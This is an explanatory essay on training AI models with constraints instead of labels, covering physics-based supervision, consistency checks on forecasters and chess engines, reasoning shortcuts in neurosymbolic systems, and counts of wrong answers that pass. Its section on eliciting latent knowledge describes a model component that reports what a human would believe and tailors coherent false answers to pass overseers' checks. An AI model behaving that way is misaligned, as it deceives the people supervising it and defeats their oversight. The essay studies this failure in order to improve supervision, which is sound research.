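# Coherent but false: can constraints alone supervise a capable AI model?

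## What does it mean to supervise a model by constraints alone?

Constraint-only supervision means training an AI model without giving it any correct answers. In ordinary supervised learning, people collect examples, label each one with the right answer, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. Trainers who use constraints instead write down relations that every correct set of outputs must satisfy, and adjust the model until its outputs satisfy them. For example, the probability of rain tomorrow and the probability of no rain must add up to one. Anyone can check that constraint without knowing the correct value of either probability.

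Sometimes people use constraints to save the time of labelling thousands of images by hand. The harder case is when nobody has the answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) work with chess positions that engines judge better than any human player, events that have not happened yet, and legal decisions on which people disagree. In a companion blog post of the same name, Fluri and Paleka set two conditions for applying their method to a task: people find it hard to verify the outputs directly, but they have checks that can show some outputs to be wrong.

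They used such checks to test finished models. Using them to train a model invites the objection that an optimizer strong enough to satisfy every constraint may do so with answers that agree with one another but are false. Such answers are a coherent fabrication, whether or not the model in any sense "knows" that they are false.

### Learning height from a parabola

*Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge* (Stewart and Ermon, 2017) was an early demonstration that constraints can replace labels. Supervised training looks for the function f that minimizes the total mismatch between each output f(x) and its label y. Stewart and Ermon instead minimized the sum of a penalty g(x, f(x)) for breaking a constraint and a regularization term R(f), which favours some functions (usually simpler ones) over others. Neither term contains y, and they used labels only afterwards,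 to score the result.

The first experiment used 602 images from 65 throws of a pillow across the view of a laptop webcam. The network had to output the pillow's height in each frame. The height of a thrown object traces a parabola over time, and gravity fixes how sharply it curves. So for every run of five frames, the program found the parabola with the right curvature that was closest to the network's five outputs, and penalized the network for the total distance between them and that curve. The network started from random weights, and after 4,000 training steps its outputs on new images had a correlation of 90.1% with heights measured by hand, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on labels and an expected 12.1% for random output.

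This is a striking result for a loss that contains one equation of motion, and Stewart and Ermon call it surprising. The equation does not fix the zero point of the height scale. It also allows a more serious error. A thrown object moves sideways at a steady speed, and adding a steady drift to a parabola does not change its curvature, so a network that reported height plus some multiple of sideways position would also satisfy the equation. The trained network ended up close to the true height anyway, and the constraint does not explain why.

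In their next experiment, Stewart and Ermon trained a network to find the horizontal position of a person walking across the frame, using the constraint that velocity is constant over short stretches. If the positions y satisfy that constraint, so do λy + C for any numbers λ and C. When λ is zero, the network outputs the same number for every image, which satisfies the constraint perfectly but ignores the input. An uninformative output that satisfies the constraint is called a degenerate solution. The pillow experiment did not have this problem because its constraint required a curved path, and a constant output is a flat line. In the walking experiment, the network converged to this solution every time unless a safeguard was added.

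Stewart and Ermon called the constraint "necessary, but not sufficient" and added two terms to the loss. One rewarded the network for spreading its outputs out. Since that reward alone would push λ towards infinity, the other penalized outputs outside the range 0 to 10. The network's outputs had a 95.4% correlation with the true positions, compared with 80.5% for the same network trained on labels. The comparison slightly favours the constraint-trained network. The labelled network
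had badly overfitted the 11 short walks it was trained on, with a correlation of 99.8% on the training images. And before scoring the constraint-trained network, Stewart and Ermon used the labels to find the best scale and offset for each walk, which removes from the score the very errors in λ and C that the constraint permits.

Stewart and Ermon's last experiment used a logical constraint instead of physics. The images showed up to four video-game characters, and Mario was present whenever Peach was. One network had to detect Peach and another Mario, and the only constraint was that the first detection implies the second. Answering "both" for every image satisfies it. They therefore added three terms, which encouraged the answer to stay the same when the image is reflected, the outputs to vary from image to image, and the networks to use the permitted combinations about equally often. Training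 failed if they removed any one of them.

Even with all three in place, a false solution scored as well as the truth. The networks could answer correctly about Peach but reverse the answer about Mario whenever Peach was absent. They would then label images with neither character "Mario alone" and images of Mario alone "neither", without changing any term in the loss. Stewart and Ermon ruled this out by designing each network to decide from a single small region of the image, which suits detecting a character. The networks then described all 128 test images correctly.

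The method worked with help from the added terms and the network's wiring, each of which supplied knowledge about the right answer that the constraint lacked. Stewart and Ermon could tell what was missing because they could look at the pictures. If no human could answer the question, nobody could notice an error like the Mario network's reversed answers.

### What a violation proves

Fluri and colleagues define a constraint in general terms as a pair of relations, P among inputs x₁, …, xₙ and Q among their unknown true answers y₁, …, yₙ, such that whenever P holds of the inputs, Q must hold of the true answers. In chess, P might be "the second position is the first with the players' roles exchanged" and Q "the player to move has the same prospects in both". For forecasts, P might be "the first event cannot happen without the second" and Q "the first is no more probable than the second", so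 a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

If a model's outputs break Q, at least one of them is wrong, because the true answers satisfy Q. The check does not show which outputs are wrong, but it is powerful because it needs no grader better than the model. Fluri and colleagues used it to test Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level. Rotating or reflecting a chess position without pawns makes no difference to the game, so they gave the engine rotated and reflected versions of 200,000 such generated positions. In 0.6% of cases, its evaluations differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers could tell that the engine had misjudged at least one version of each of those positions without knowing the right value of any of them.

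Passing a consistency check does not show that a forecast is correct. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of surviving the group stage passes, but so do forecasters who give 2% and 3%, or 90% and 95%, and they cannot all be right. Fluri and colleagues warn that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs", meaning that a tester who tries some inputs can miss violations on others. Training on constraints has a further problem, because a model could pass every check on every input and still be wrong throughout.

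Passing a check is still evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers often fail the check and right answers never do. The strength of that evidence depends on how often wrong answers fail, and training a model to pass pushes that rate towards zero. The rate can be low even without such training. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports tests of two families of frontier models on four sets of financial questions, which the researchers varied in ten ways. Of all the incorrect answers, 60% scored at least 0.8 for consistency, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. A filter set at 0.8 would therefore let most of the errors through. A user can't work out from these figures how likely a consistent answer is to be wrong, because that also depends on how many answers were right.

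The feasible set contains all the outputs that satisfy every constraint. It includes the truth if the constraints hold. The walking constraint holds only approximately, because people change pace as they walk. The penalty is zero for every member of the set. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses a logic solver to list the wrong members for small problems. The paper traces them to symmetries, which are changes to the outputs that leave every constraint satisfied, such as calling every 1 a 2 and every 2 a 1.

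### Three ways to pass and be wrong

A degenerate solution can also produce varied outputs. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, describe a classifier of handwritten digits that receives no labels for the digit 6. Instead, it receives the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, the image is a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never answering "9" for an upside-down image. The "if" part is then never true, so the rule holds vacuously and training gives the network no information about what a 6 looks like. People can usually spot degenerate solutions by inspecting the outputs, because an answer is missing or never varies.

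A model can also learn a wrong pattern that is varied and responsive to its inputs. Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules call this a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings that still satisfies the rules. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The network may report a red light whenever it detects either one, and every decision to stop is still correct. The mistake becomes dangerous if the rule changes, for example to let the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the road.

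Takemura and Inoue count such assignments in a small case. They train a network on pairs of digit images that form only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums determine how the network must read 0 and 1. The other two hold whenever it reads a 2 as some number a, a 3 as 5 − a and a 4 as 6 − a. With answers limited to the digits 0 to 4, a can be 2, 3 or 4, so three readings fit all four sums, but only one is correct. This ambiguity remains even though the network is trained with the correct totals, which constraint-only supervision doesn't allow.

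In the remaining case, the model could give the true answer but gives a different one. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, analysed this case in its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In the report's example, an AI predicts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond, and a component called the reporter answers people's questions about the vault. If a thief tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, the AI's internal state may represent the theft. The reporter can translate that state into an honest answer, or it can say whatever a person watching the video would believe. One proposed remedy is to compare the reporter's answers across many situations and penalize inconsistencies. But according to the report, a bad reporter can then play the "look consistent game" by tailoring its answers to the checks that people can apply.

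The center suspects that some cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks would determine the truth on their own. But it calls its argument "very far from watertight", because under some consistency check, honest answers might take much less computation than a consistent set of lies.

A model that has learned the wrong pattern can look exactly the same from outside as one that represents the truth but doesn't report it. The first needs more information about the world, while the second needs a training signal that favours reporting the truth.

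### The argument in premises

The case against constraint-only supervision fits in a few lines:

1. The feasible set has false members.
2. Training does not distinguish the false members from the truth.
3. A strong optimizer reaches the feasible set.

Therefore nothing in the training signal selects the truth.

Stewart and Ermon wrote that, with luck, functions that satisfy the constraints but get the answers wrong will either not exist or be "too strange to converge to in practice". If they do not exist, premise 1 fails. If they exist but training does not reach them, premise 2 fails.

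Their own experiments support premise 1 for small sets of constraints. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals for getting models to report what they know, argues that larger sets also leave gaps. For example, answers about a vault on Earth put almost no constraint on answers about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A more serious gap is that when someone may have tampered with the camera, the footage often cannot show whether they did.

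Premise 2 is true by definition if "training" means the constraint penalty, which is zero for every member of the feasible set. But training also includes the network's architecture, the regularization term and, for a language model, what it learned from text beforehand. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) answer the objection by arguing that a pretrained model has learned from so much factual text that most coherent falsehoods conflict with what it learned and score worse than the truth. Their guarantee requires the true set of answers to score better than the average set drawn from the pretrained model. If it doesn't, they accept that the process may settle on a coherent falsehood, and they leave open whether the pretrained knowledge is ever enough to single out one answer. This is a serious reply to premise 2 in its broad sense, but they also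 concede the narrow conclusion, because the information that picks out the truth comes from the pretraining text and the search for coherence only uses it.

A method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows how much the results can depend on that prior knowledge. Within each group of logically linked questions, one version of the algorithm keeps the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability and changes the others to fit. This corrects the other answers if the kept one is right and spreads the error if it is wrong, but the group passes the consistency check either way.

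Each premise can be tested. Premise 1 depends on how many wrong answers satisfy a typical set of constraints, whether adding constraints removes them, and whether a false theory can be consistent with itself and with all the evidence anyone has checked. The evidence for premise 2 is whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate, and which answer a model gives when many would satisfy the constraints. Premise 3 depends on which answers optimizers reach, including whether a language model rewarded only for agreeing with itself collapses to a single answer, and whether more capable models fabricate more coherently. If all three premises hold, information about the truth has to come from outside the constraints, through an anchor such as one known label or one observed outcome, and it becomes important to know how little of this information would be enough.

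## How many wrong answers pass a typical set of constraints?

The number depends on the constraints. If a model forecasts unrelated events, the laws of probability exclude no answer to the basic questions. If logical rules link the model's answers, we can count the wrong ones that pass, and the counts range from zero to a number with 692 digits.

### Forecasts of unrelated events

Suppose a model forecasts n yes-or-no events that are logically independent, meaning that any combination of them could happen. Two events can combine in four ways (both happen, only the first, only the second, or neither), and n events can combine in 2ⁿ ways. Forecasts are coherent if they come from a probability distribution over these combinations, which assigns each combination a non-negative number, with all the numbers adding up to one. Because the total is fixed, the last number follows from the others, so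 2ⁿ − 1 of them are free. That makes 3 free numbers for two events and 1,023 for ten.

Those numbers determine the answer to every question that anyone can build from the events with "and", "or" and "not". Three events give 256 such questions with different meanings, and seven numbers determine all 256 answers. The laws of probability therefore tightly restrict how the answers fit together, but they place no limit on the basic forecasts, which are the probabilities of the n events themselves. If we choose any n probabilities, treat the events as statistically independent, and multiply to get the probability of each combination, the result is always a coherent distribution with exactly the chosen forecasts.

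For example, suppose one forecaster gives event A a probability of 0.8 and event B a probability of 0.7, and treats them as independent. The probability of both is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the probability of at least one is 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.56 = 0.94. A second forecaster believes the reverse about each event, and gives A 0.2 and B 0.3. For the second forecaster, the probability of both is 0.06 and the probability of at least one is 0.44.

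Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested forecasting models with ten checks. All ten are laws of probability, so any coherent set of forecasts passes them. Here are five of them, applied to both forecasters:

| What the check requires | Original forecasts | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 |
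| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.8 + 0.7 = 0.94 + 0.56 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44 + 0.06 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.94 = 0.8 + 0.14 | 0.44 = 0.2 + 0.24 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.8 = 0.56 + 0.24 | 0.2 = 0.06 + 0.14 |

Now suppose both events happen. Forecasters are usually judged by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the two basic forecasts, the original forecaster scores (0.2² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.065, and the mirror image scores (0.8² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.565. Someone who knew nothing and always answered 0.5 would score 0.25, much better than the mirror image. If neither event happens, the original forecaster and the mirror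 image swap scores. The checks give the same results either way because they do not use the outcomes.

The mirror image passes because swapping "happens" and "does not happen" throughout only relabels the combinations. The original probability of neither event, 0.06, becomes the mirror image's probability of both, and the four numbers still add up to one. Reversing only some of the events also preserves coherence. With ten events there are 1,024 ways to choose which ones to reverse, including reversing none, so every coherent set of forecasts has 1,023 reversed versions that are also coherent. Averaging these versions with different weights produces many more, since any weighted average of two coherent distributions is coherent.

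A finer measure of consistency would not separate the two forecasters either. Paleka and colleagues score a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Coherent forecasts allow no such profit, so both forecasters score zero. In practice, the set of forecasts that passes is slightly larger than the coherent set, because the researchers tolerate violations up to the equivalent of giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election.

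Suppose a model must answer yes or no to whether A will happen, whether B will, whether both will and whether at least one will. There are 16 patterns of answers, of which four are logically possible and one is true. Logic therefore excludes 12 of the 15 wrong patterns, but the remaining three include every possible combination of wrong answers about A and B. For n independent events, all 2ⁿ − 1 wrong sets of answers about the individual events pass. Similarly, any labelling of statements as true or false can satisfy a constraint that links each statement only to its own negation.

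Real questions are often related, which helps constraints rule out more wrong answers. In the World Cup example, only three combinations of winning and surviving the group stage are possible, so two numbers are free. The constraint excludes half of all possible pairs of forecasts and lets the other half pass. It also breaks the mirror symmetry, since reversing forecasts of 50% for winning and 60% for surviving gives 50% and 40%, which fails the check.

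### How to count reasoning shortcuts

Systems that join a neural network to logical rules have the same problem, known as reasoning shortcuts. The network reads the contents of an image, such as two handwritten digits or the objects in a street scene. Fixed rules then turn that reading into a conclusion, such as the sum of the digits or a decision to stop the car. The training data includes the correct conclusions but not the correct readings, so a wrong reading passes if it leads to the correct conclusions.

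Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formula for the number of shortcuts. Let g stand for the true contents of an image, such as "3 and 5", and β(g) for the conclusion that follows from them, here 8. Let α be the function from the true contents to the contents that the network reports. The network gets every training conclusion right if

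β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The number of readings that pass equals the number of functions α that meet this condition. One is the true reading, α(g) = g, and the others are shortcuts. The formula assumes that each image has only one correct reading, each reading leads to only one conclusion, and the network is flexible enough to learn any α.

The count is simple if the training data cover all possible contents and the network reads the whole image at once. Suppose M contents lead to the same conclusion. For each of them, the network can report any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities. The total is the product of these numbers over all the conclusions.

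In a later overview, Marconato and colleagues work through a very small case in which the image shows two bits and the conclusion is whether they differ. The contents 00 and 11 lead to "same", and 01 and 10 lead to "different", so 2² × 2² = 16 readings pass, and 15 of them are wrong. With three bits, where the conclusion is whether the number of ones is odd or even, four contents lead to each conclusion and 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 readings pass. For the sum of two handwritten digits, up to ten pairs share a total, and the same calculation gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ readings. These counts already assume that the training set contains every possible combination, so more data would not reduce them.

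A different network design, which reads each digit separately and in the same way wherever it appears, can reduce the number of shortcuts to zero. An image of two 3s has the total 6, and only 3 gives 6 when added to itself. The same argument works for every digit. No shortcuts remain for three bits either. Three zeros contain an even number of ones, but a network that read each 0 as a 1 would count three ones, which is odd. With two bits, one shortcut remains, which works like the mirror-image forecaster. The network can read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, because two bits that differ still differ after both are reversed.

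To check this, Marconato and colleagues trained networks with three methods and collected 30 runs per method that got nearly all the conclusions right. When the networks read the three bits together, all of them learned a shortcut. On sums of two digits, 83% to 100% did, depending on the method. When the networks read each symbol separately, none did. As in Stewart and Ermon's experiment with the video-game characters, the design of the network supplied information that the rules lacked.

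The formula covers only readings that give one definite answer for each image. A network can also hedge, for example by giving equal probability to two readings. Under training methods based on probability, any mixture of passing readings also passes, although some networks cannot represent every mixture. So if one shortcut exists, there can be infinitely many hedged ones.

These counts make constraint-only supervision look better than it is. Without the correct conclusions, the rule for adding digits would exclude nothing, because any two digits have some total.

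### Four digits and two sums

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Masaaki Nishino give an example small enough to solve by hand. A network must learn to read four images, one each of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. It must use each digit exactly once, which allows 24 possible readings before the other two rules are applied. Those rules are that its readings of the 0 and 3 images must add up to 3, and so must its readings of the 1 and 2 images.

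The two pairs of digits that add up to 3 are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. The network can assign either pair to the 0 and 3 images, in either order, which makes four possibilities. The remaining pair goes to the 1 and 2 images, again in either order. So 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 readings pass, and seven of those are wrong. Two of the seven get two digits right, by swapping only 1 with 2 or only 0 with 3. The other five get every digit wrong. One of them reverses the order of the digits by reading each digit d as 3 − d.

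The requirement to use each digit once rules out some readings that the other rules allow. Without it, the network could read the 0 image as any of the four digits, and the first rule would determine its reading of the 3 image. The same goes for the other pair, so 4 × 4 = 16 of the 256 possible readings would pass.

In this example, no rule connects the images of 0 and 3 to the images of 1 and 2, so the network can swap the digits within one pair without affecting the other. But shortcuts can remain even when rules connect all the images. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino show this with three images whose correct readings are 0, 1 and 2. The second reading must be one more than the first, and the third one more than the second, counting in a circle so that 0 comes after 2. The readings (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy both rules. Swapping any two digits in the correct reading breaks a rule,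 so someone who tested only for swaps would wrongly conclude that the rules allow only one answer.

### Counts on eight benchmark tasks

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino then used a logic solver to count shortcuts on eight tasks from *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024). Four tasks use MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, two involve shapes and colours, and two involve driving. The solver first counted wrong readings when a network could give several things the same name, for example by reading both 2s and 4s as 3. It then counted them again with each name used exactly once. The solver stopped when it reached 10,000.

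| Task | What the network must name | Wrong readings that pass | Wrong one-to-one readings that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 bits | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 digits | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 digits | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 digits | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 8 properties of flat shapes | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 properties of two solid objects | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
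| SDD-OIA | 21 features of computer-generated traffic scenes | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 features of real dashcam images | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

MNIST-Half is Takemura and Inoue's task with the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Each of its two wrong readings uses a digit twice, so the one-to-one requirement eliminates both.

In MNIST-EvenOdd, the rules exclude nearly every possible reading of the digits, but some wrong readings still pass. The training data contain four sums of even digits (0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8) and four sums of odd digits (1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9). If the network reads 6 as t, the sums require it to read 0 as 6 − t, 4 as 10 − t, 8 as t + 2 and 2 as 8 − t. All of these must be digits from 0 to 9, so t can be anything from 1 to 6. The odd digits also allow six solutions, so 6 × 6 = 36 readings satisfy the sums, and 35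 of them are wrong. Marconato and colleagues give seven solutions for each half, but solving their equations gives six, which matches the solver's result.

The eight sums exclude all but a tiny fraction of the ten billion ways to assign a digit to each of the ten images. One of the wrong readings that still pass is one-to-one. It adds 5 to every digit below 5 and subtracts 5 from the rest. For example, 0 + 6 becomes 5 + 1 and 4 + 8 becomes 9 + 3, so every total in the training data is correct even though every digit is wrong.

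Networks do learn such readings. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on these sums with the same three methods as before, and had them read each digit separately. They measured the results with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed and false identifications. The networks scored above 98 on the totals with two of the methods and 85 with the third, but below 1 on the digits with all three. Someone who checked only the totals would have thought the first two methods had worked almost perfectly.

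On the shape and colour tasks, the rules exclude much less. Eight names allow 40,320 one-to-one readings. Of these, 5,760 (one in seven) pass on CLE4EVR and 3,456 (about one in twelve) pass on Kandinsky. Both counts include the correct reading.

### Why the large counts may be too high

For the four tasks without digits, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino replaced the full training data with a few artificial examples that represent the main rules: two for Kandinsky, four for CLE4EVR and eight for each driving task. The full training set for BDD-OIA has about 16,000 images. Additional examples can only rule out readings, so the full data would leave at most as many shortcuts as the solver found, and perhaps far fewer. For Kandinsky, they also cut the number of properties from 18 to 8 to make the problem manageable. That probably lowers the count, so the Kandinsky figure could be too high or too low.

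To measure how much the number of examples can matter, Bortolotti and colleagues counted the readings of three bits that pass when the conclusion is whether the number of ones is odd. With all eight possible examples, 24 readings pass, because a network can put the bits in six orders, including the correct one, and for each order it can flip either none of the bits or any two of them, which gives four options. With a single training example, 192 readings pass. They also tried the rule that all three bits must be ones. With all eight examples, only the six orderings pass, but with a single example, 48 readings pass if its conclusion is "yes" and 336 if it is "no". Using one example instead of eight therefore made the count 8 to 56 times larger.

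The driving tasks would probably still have shortcuts with complete data. For BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues calculated how many readings pass if the training data contain every possible combination of features and the network reads the whole scene at once. For the choice between driving forward and stopping, 7 combinations lead to "forward" and 280 lead to "stop", so their formula gives 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰, a number with 692 digits.

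That figure is less alarming than it looks, because it counts every way of mapping each scene to any other scene with the same conclusion, and nearly all of these mappings have no pattern. Stewart and Ermon hoped training would never reach such strange solutions. Simple mappings, such as treating pedestrians as red lights, are more worrying, and the total does not show how many of those there are. It does show that the rules and the correct decisions, even with unlimited data, fall far short of determining what is in the picture.

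### What makes some tasks tighter than others

The digit tasks allow few wrong readings, partly because each rule gives an exact number. Once a network has read one digit in a sum, the total determines the other. If a digit appears in several sums, misreading it forces other mistakes. In MNIST-Half, reading 2 as 3 forces the network to read 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

The fixed range of digits also limits how many answers satisfy the constraints. MNIST-EvenOdd has ten unknown readings and eight equations, which leaves two numbers free, one for the even digits and one for the odd. If the network could answer with any number, the equations would have infinitely many solutions. They have only 36 because most choices of the two free numbers would require a digit below 0 or above 9. Forecasts are also limited to a range, 0 to 1, but for independent events this range excludes none of the basic forecasts.

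The rules for driving are much looser. In BDD-OIA, a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle requires the car to stop. The decision to stop therefore shows that at least one of them is present, but not which. Each of the car's decisions also has only two possible values, while the sum of two digits has 19.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino looked for a way to recognize a safe set of rules by its general form and found only partial tests. Connecting all the images through shared rules is not enough to guarantee a single answer, as the example with the circle shows. It isn't necessary either, because MNIST-Half has two unconnected groups of digits and still allows only a single one-to-one reading. The researchers leave open exactly which conditions guarantee a single answer.

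### Why exact counts are hard to get

Without a general test, we have to search for wrong readings one set of rules at a time. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino prove that counting these readings exactly is #P-complete. This means it is at least as hard as every other problem in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist when a computer can quickly check any proposed solution.

The proof turns any logical formula into a reading task. Each variable becomes a pair of items, one to be read as "true" and the other as "false", so every one-to-one reading assigns true or false to each variable. The proof designates one reading as the intended one and adds a rule that accepts any other reading exactly when it makes the formula true. An extra variable ensures that the intended reading is not itself a solution. The number of shortcuts therefore equals the number of ways to make the formula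 true, and counting those is a standard #P-complete problem.

Checking whether any shortcut exists is also hard in general. Confirming that none exists is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution, which is a coNP-complete task. A method that did this quickly for every set of rules would prove that P equals NP, and nobody has found one.

These results describe the worst case, and particular tasks can be much easier. The solver took about half a second or less on each of the eight benchmarks, and it proved that MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math have no one-to-one shortcuts. On the larger tasks it could stop counting at 10,000, because even one wrong reading shows that the rules do not determine the answer, so more constraints or some labels are needed.

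This kind of search requires someone to write all the rules and possible answers in a formal language. That is practical for ten digits or 21 features of a street scene. Nobody has such a list for everything a language model might say in answer to an open question, so the number of coherent wrong answers is unknown for open questions.

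## Does adding more constraints narrow the choice enough?

Adding constraints sometimes narrows the choice enough. A new constraint never allows new wrong answers, and a few dozen independent constraints can rule out all of a trillion wrong answers. But some wrong answers satisfy every constraint of a given kind, so adding more of that kind doesn't rule them out. That requires a different kind of constraint or a label.

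### The case for yes

The feasible set contains every answer that satisfies all the constraints. Adding a constraint removes any answers that violate it, so the set shrinks or stays the same. Similarly, Marconato and colleagues prove that when a network learns several tasks at once, the readings that succeed on all the tasks are exactly those that would succeed on a single task combining their rules.

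The number of wrong candidates can fall very fast as checks are added. If a fraction q of N wrong candidates passes each check, independently of the other checks, about N × qᵐ remain after m checks. Forty yes-or-no questions have 2⁴⁰ possible sets of answers, or about 1.1 trillion, and all but one are wrong. If half the wrong sets pass each check, about a million remain after 20 checks, 1,024 after 30 and one after 40. After 50 checks, the chance that any wrong set remains is only about one in a thousand.

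Weaker checks also work if there are enough of them. If each check lets through 90% of wrong sets, it takes about 263 checks to narrow the candidates to one. The number of checks needed grows only in proportion to the number of questions, even though each extra question doubles the number of candidates.

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, derive a similar formula for systems that combine a neural network with logical rules. They assume that the network already groups images by what they show and gives each group a different name, so it only has to learn which name goes with which group. They show that a network can learn the correct names from examples if exactly one assignment of names satisfies the rules. To keep the error rate below ε, it needs more than (1/κ) × log(B/ε) examples, where κ depends on the data and B on the task. Equivalently, B × e^(−κn)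 must be less than ε after n examples, so each example shrinks the error by a constant factor, just as each check shrinks the number of candidates.

Experiments also show that a second rule can make a large difference. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of handwritten digits, using the same three methods as in their other tests. Networks that learned only from the sums had an F1 score of 0 out of 100 for reading the digits. With only the products, they scored 38 to 78, depending on the method, and with two of the methods they always misread one of the digits. With both sums and products, they scored 98 to 100.

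### Checks that add nothing new

The formula N × qᵐ assumes the constraints are independent, but many follow from earlier ones. If every remaining candidate already satisfies a new constraint, q is 1 for that constraint and it eliminates no candidates.

Constraints that come with new questions can leave the original choice as wide as before. Suppose the 40 questions ask whether 40 unrelated events will happen. There are 780 pairs of events, and for each pair we also ask the model whether both will happen. The answer must be yes exactly when the model answers yes for each event separately. The 820 questions have 2⁸²⁰ possible sets of answers, and each check halves the number of remaining sets, so the 780 checks leave 2⁴⁰. These still include every possible set of answers to the original 40 questions, because each check removes only the uncertainty that its own new question added.

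Checks can also overlap because a model that makes a mistake on one wording of a question often makes the same mistake on the next, so the second wording tests very little. In the financial-question tests in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, about 47% of incorrect answers stayed exactly the same when the researchers varied the question in ten ways. If each variant had been an independent check that half the wrong answers passed, only about 0.1% would have passed all ten.

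Adding more examples of the same weak rule may not narrow the choice. Takemura and Inoue trained networks on sums of two digits, but gave them only the remainder after dividing each sum by a number k. When k was between 2 and 5, every method struggled to learn the digits, whether it had 100 training examples or 25,600. If k is 5, a network can read every 1 as a 6 and every 6 as a 1 without changing any remainder, so no number of examples can rule out this swap.

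### An optimizer needs only a few survivors

With 1,024 wrong sets of answers left after 30 checks, a random guess would have about one chance in a billion of passing, so a tester could reasonably treat a pass as strong evidence. But training, unlike random guessing, adjusts the model until its outputs pass. If the correct set and all 1,024 wrong ones pass, the checks don't steer training toward the correct one.

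A model can learn wrong answers even when the constraints leave very few of them. On MNIST-EvenOdd, only about four in a billion possible readings of the digits satisfy all the sums, yet the trained networks got nearly every digit wrong.

Takemura and Inoue also found a degenerate solution in their experiment with the unlabelled digit 6, where a network could satisfy the rule by never answering "9" for an upside-down 6. A plain network trained without the rule avoided "9" on 33% of these images. With the rule, four of the seven methods they tested avoided "9" on 94% to 100% of them, but recognized no 6s. A fifth recognized 8% of the 6s. The other two, including their own, recognized 92% and 98%, so not every method learns the degenerate solution.

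### A change that every constraint allows

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues ask which second task best complements addition. Their example has two training images, one showing 4 and 5 and the other showing 3 and 2. The network reads each digit separately and learns from the sums, 9 and 5. They consider adding either the product of the two digits or the order, meaning whether the first digit is greater than the second. The number of readings that pass is easy to work out:

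| What the network learns from | Readings of 4 and 5 | Readings of 3 and 2 | Total, including the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Sum and order | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum, product and order | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum and product leave four readings, not just the correct one as the overview states. A network can read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, swap 2 and 3, or do both without changing the sum or the product. The product removes many more readings than the order does, but it cannot remove these swaps, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on the order of the numbers. Learning the order rules out both swaps. Another image that pairs 4 with 6 would rule out the first swap, because only 4 appears in both pairs, but the network could still swap 2 and 3.

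The same reasoning applies to any set of constraints:

1. The truth, y, satisfies every constraint.
2. Suppose a change T preserves every constraint, so that whenever some outputs satisfy a constraint, the changed outputs satisfy it too.
3. Then T(y), the changed version of the truth, also satisfies every constraint.
4. If T(y) differs from y, it is a false answer that passes.

This proof doesn't depend on the number of constraints. If T preserves ten constraints and we add a thousand more that it also preserves, T(y) still passes them all. For example, reversing every forecast for unrelated events preserves all the laws of probability, so testing more laws would never expose the mirror-image forecaster. Stewart and Ermon's walking constraint has the same weakness, because shifting or stretching all the positions keeps the velocity constant.

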